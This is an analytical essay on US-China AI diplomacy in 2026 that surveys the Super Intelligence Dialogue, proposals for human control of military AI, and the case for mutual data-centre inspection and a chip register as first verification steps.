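The American government says it wants more openness about AI but no international regulator. Before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). In November he said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he also said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and promised not to allow anything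 that would stifle the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

China's public position is more favorable to international rules. After the September summit, China said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control. Its foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while Washington divides the subject among several agencies, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In July, Xi Jinping said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". China also insists that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, meaning controls like those the United States places on chips.

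Neither government offers in these statements to admit foreign inspectors to a data centre. Trump's remarks are hard to reconcile with an international licensor or owner, and China's objection to barriers applies to licensing by the supplier countries. Mutual inspection, in which each country checks the other without a new international authority, still conflicts least with what both governments have said.

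### Diplomacy and accords in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May (CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). After they met in Washington in September, the United States issued a statement in which it named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, promised another exchange by November and announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The *War on the Rocks* article on building confidence points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification or enforcement. It classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid accidental conflict.

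Bessent had said that a further meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. After it took place on 19 November, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That statement calls for cooperation without recording a commitment. Even a firm commitment would be hard to verify, because an outsider could not tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without consideration. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. Officials expected the two presidents to meet again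 in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

*Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, contains more specific proposals from an unofficial group of experts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants red lines that forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries mean the same thing by it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. These rules of conduct would have no inspectors to check them, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. The hotline might also go unanswered. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer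 American calls about a suspected spy balloon.

A second unofficial paper, by Chinese and Western researchers, is about verification itself. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, examines how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that somebody can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing. The paper commits nobody to anything, but in it Chinese and Western experts have at least jointly set out what they might verify.

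The voluntary White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six American companies signed on 29 September, mentions audits but does not require them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official who negotiated binding agreements for the American committee that screens foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, by contrast, the signatories say they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

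The accord could still encourage audits that American officials and the public find useful, but it gives China nothing it could check. A government worried about a rival's secret programme would be unlikely to accept an auditor hired by the rival's own companies. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues that developers' reports on their own systems do not replace outside verification.

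Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security on 18 November, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. Their model is a proposal that no government has adopted. As of early December 2026, the agreements governments had made did not provide for them to verify one another, and no government had backed the proposals that did.

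### Inspection as a first step

Supporters of starting with inspection can point to this record. If two governments cannot yet settle the details of an incident channel, they will not soon share ownership of TSMC. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that even agreed red lines are more than the next phase of the dialogue can deliver. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and produce several overlapping arrangements rather than a single treaty. It adds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks, so American inspectors would lack an obvious counterpart.

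The wider climate for arms control is also poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February without a successor. It says that the old treaty system is unlikely to be rebuilt among three nuclear powers, but that cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier than on either subject alone.

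In August 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed that the United States prepare for verification before any negotiations begin. The American government and industry would develop verification tools together, offer prizes for them and build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would improve their monitoring of foreign computing power, and officials would use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. IFP chose policies that it thinks would be worthwhile even if the feared risks never appeared. Better intelligence would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because a state that can monitor more from outside needs less access inside. However, IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machinery to extend the American lead, and China may not want to discuss transparency with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

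This approach has some historical support, but not on a useful timescale. In 1963 the superpowers set up a hotline but failed to agree on visits to test sites. In 1987 they created permanent centres for exchanging warnings and let inspectors live outside each other's missile plants. That progress took 24 years and owed more to a change of policy in Moscow than to any steady growth of trust. Such steps can also be reversed, as in 2023, when Russia stopped giving other European states information about its armed forces.

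Critics can reply that weak inspection might be worse than none, because governments would relax. That depends on how governments read a clean report. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors would notice cheating 30% of the time. A clean report should lower its estimate only to about 15%, compared with about 2% if inspectors would notice cheating 90% of the time. The danger is that politicians treat a clean report from weak inspection like one from strong inspection and cut back their own intelligence work. In Iraq, inspections of safeguarded sites produced reassuring reports while a bomb programme was under way in buildings nearby.

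The objection is sound, but it is a stronger argument against overselling inspection than against starting with it. An inspectorate could publish its estimated chance of detecting each kind of violation and list the places it may not enter. The founding agreement could also set dates for expanding inspectors' rights, so that the expansion didn't have to wait for a scandal. If a government refused those dates at the outset, other governments would learn something about how much inspection it intended to accept.

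A bigger problem with "inspection first" is that American export licences came first, because they did not need China's consent. Inspection is the easiest first step only among the measures that need the rival's agreement. If states stop there, the stock of untracked chips will keep growing. It would therefore make sense for states to start a shared register of new chips at the same time as the first inspections, and leave the argument over vetoes and ownership for later.
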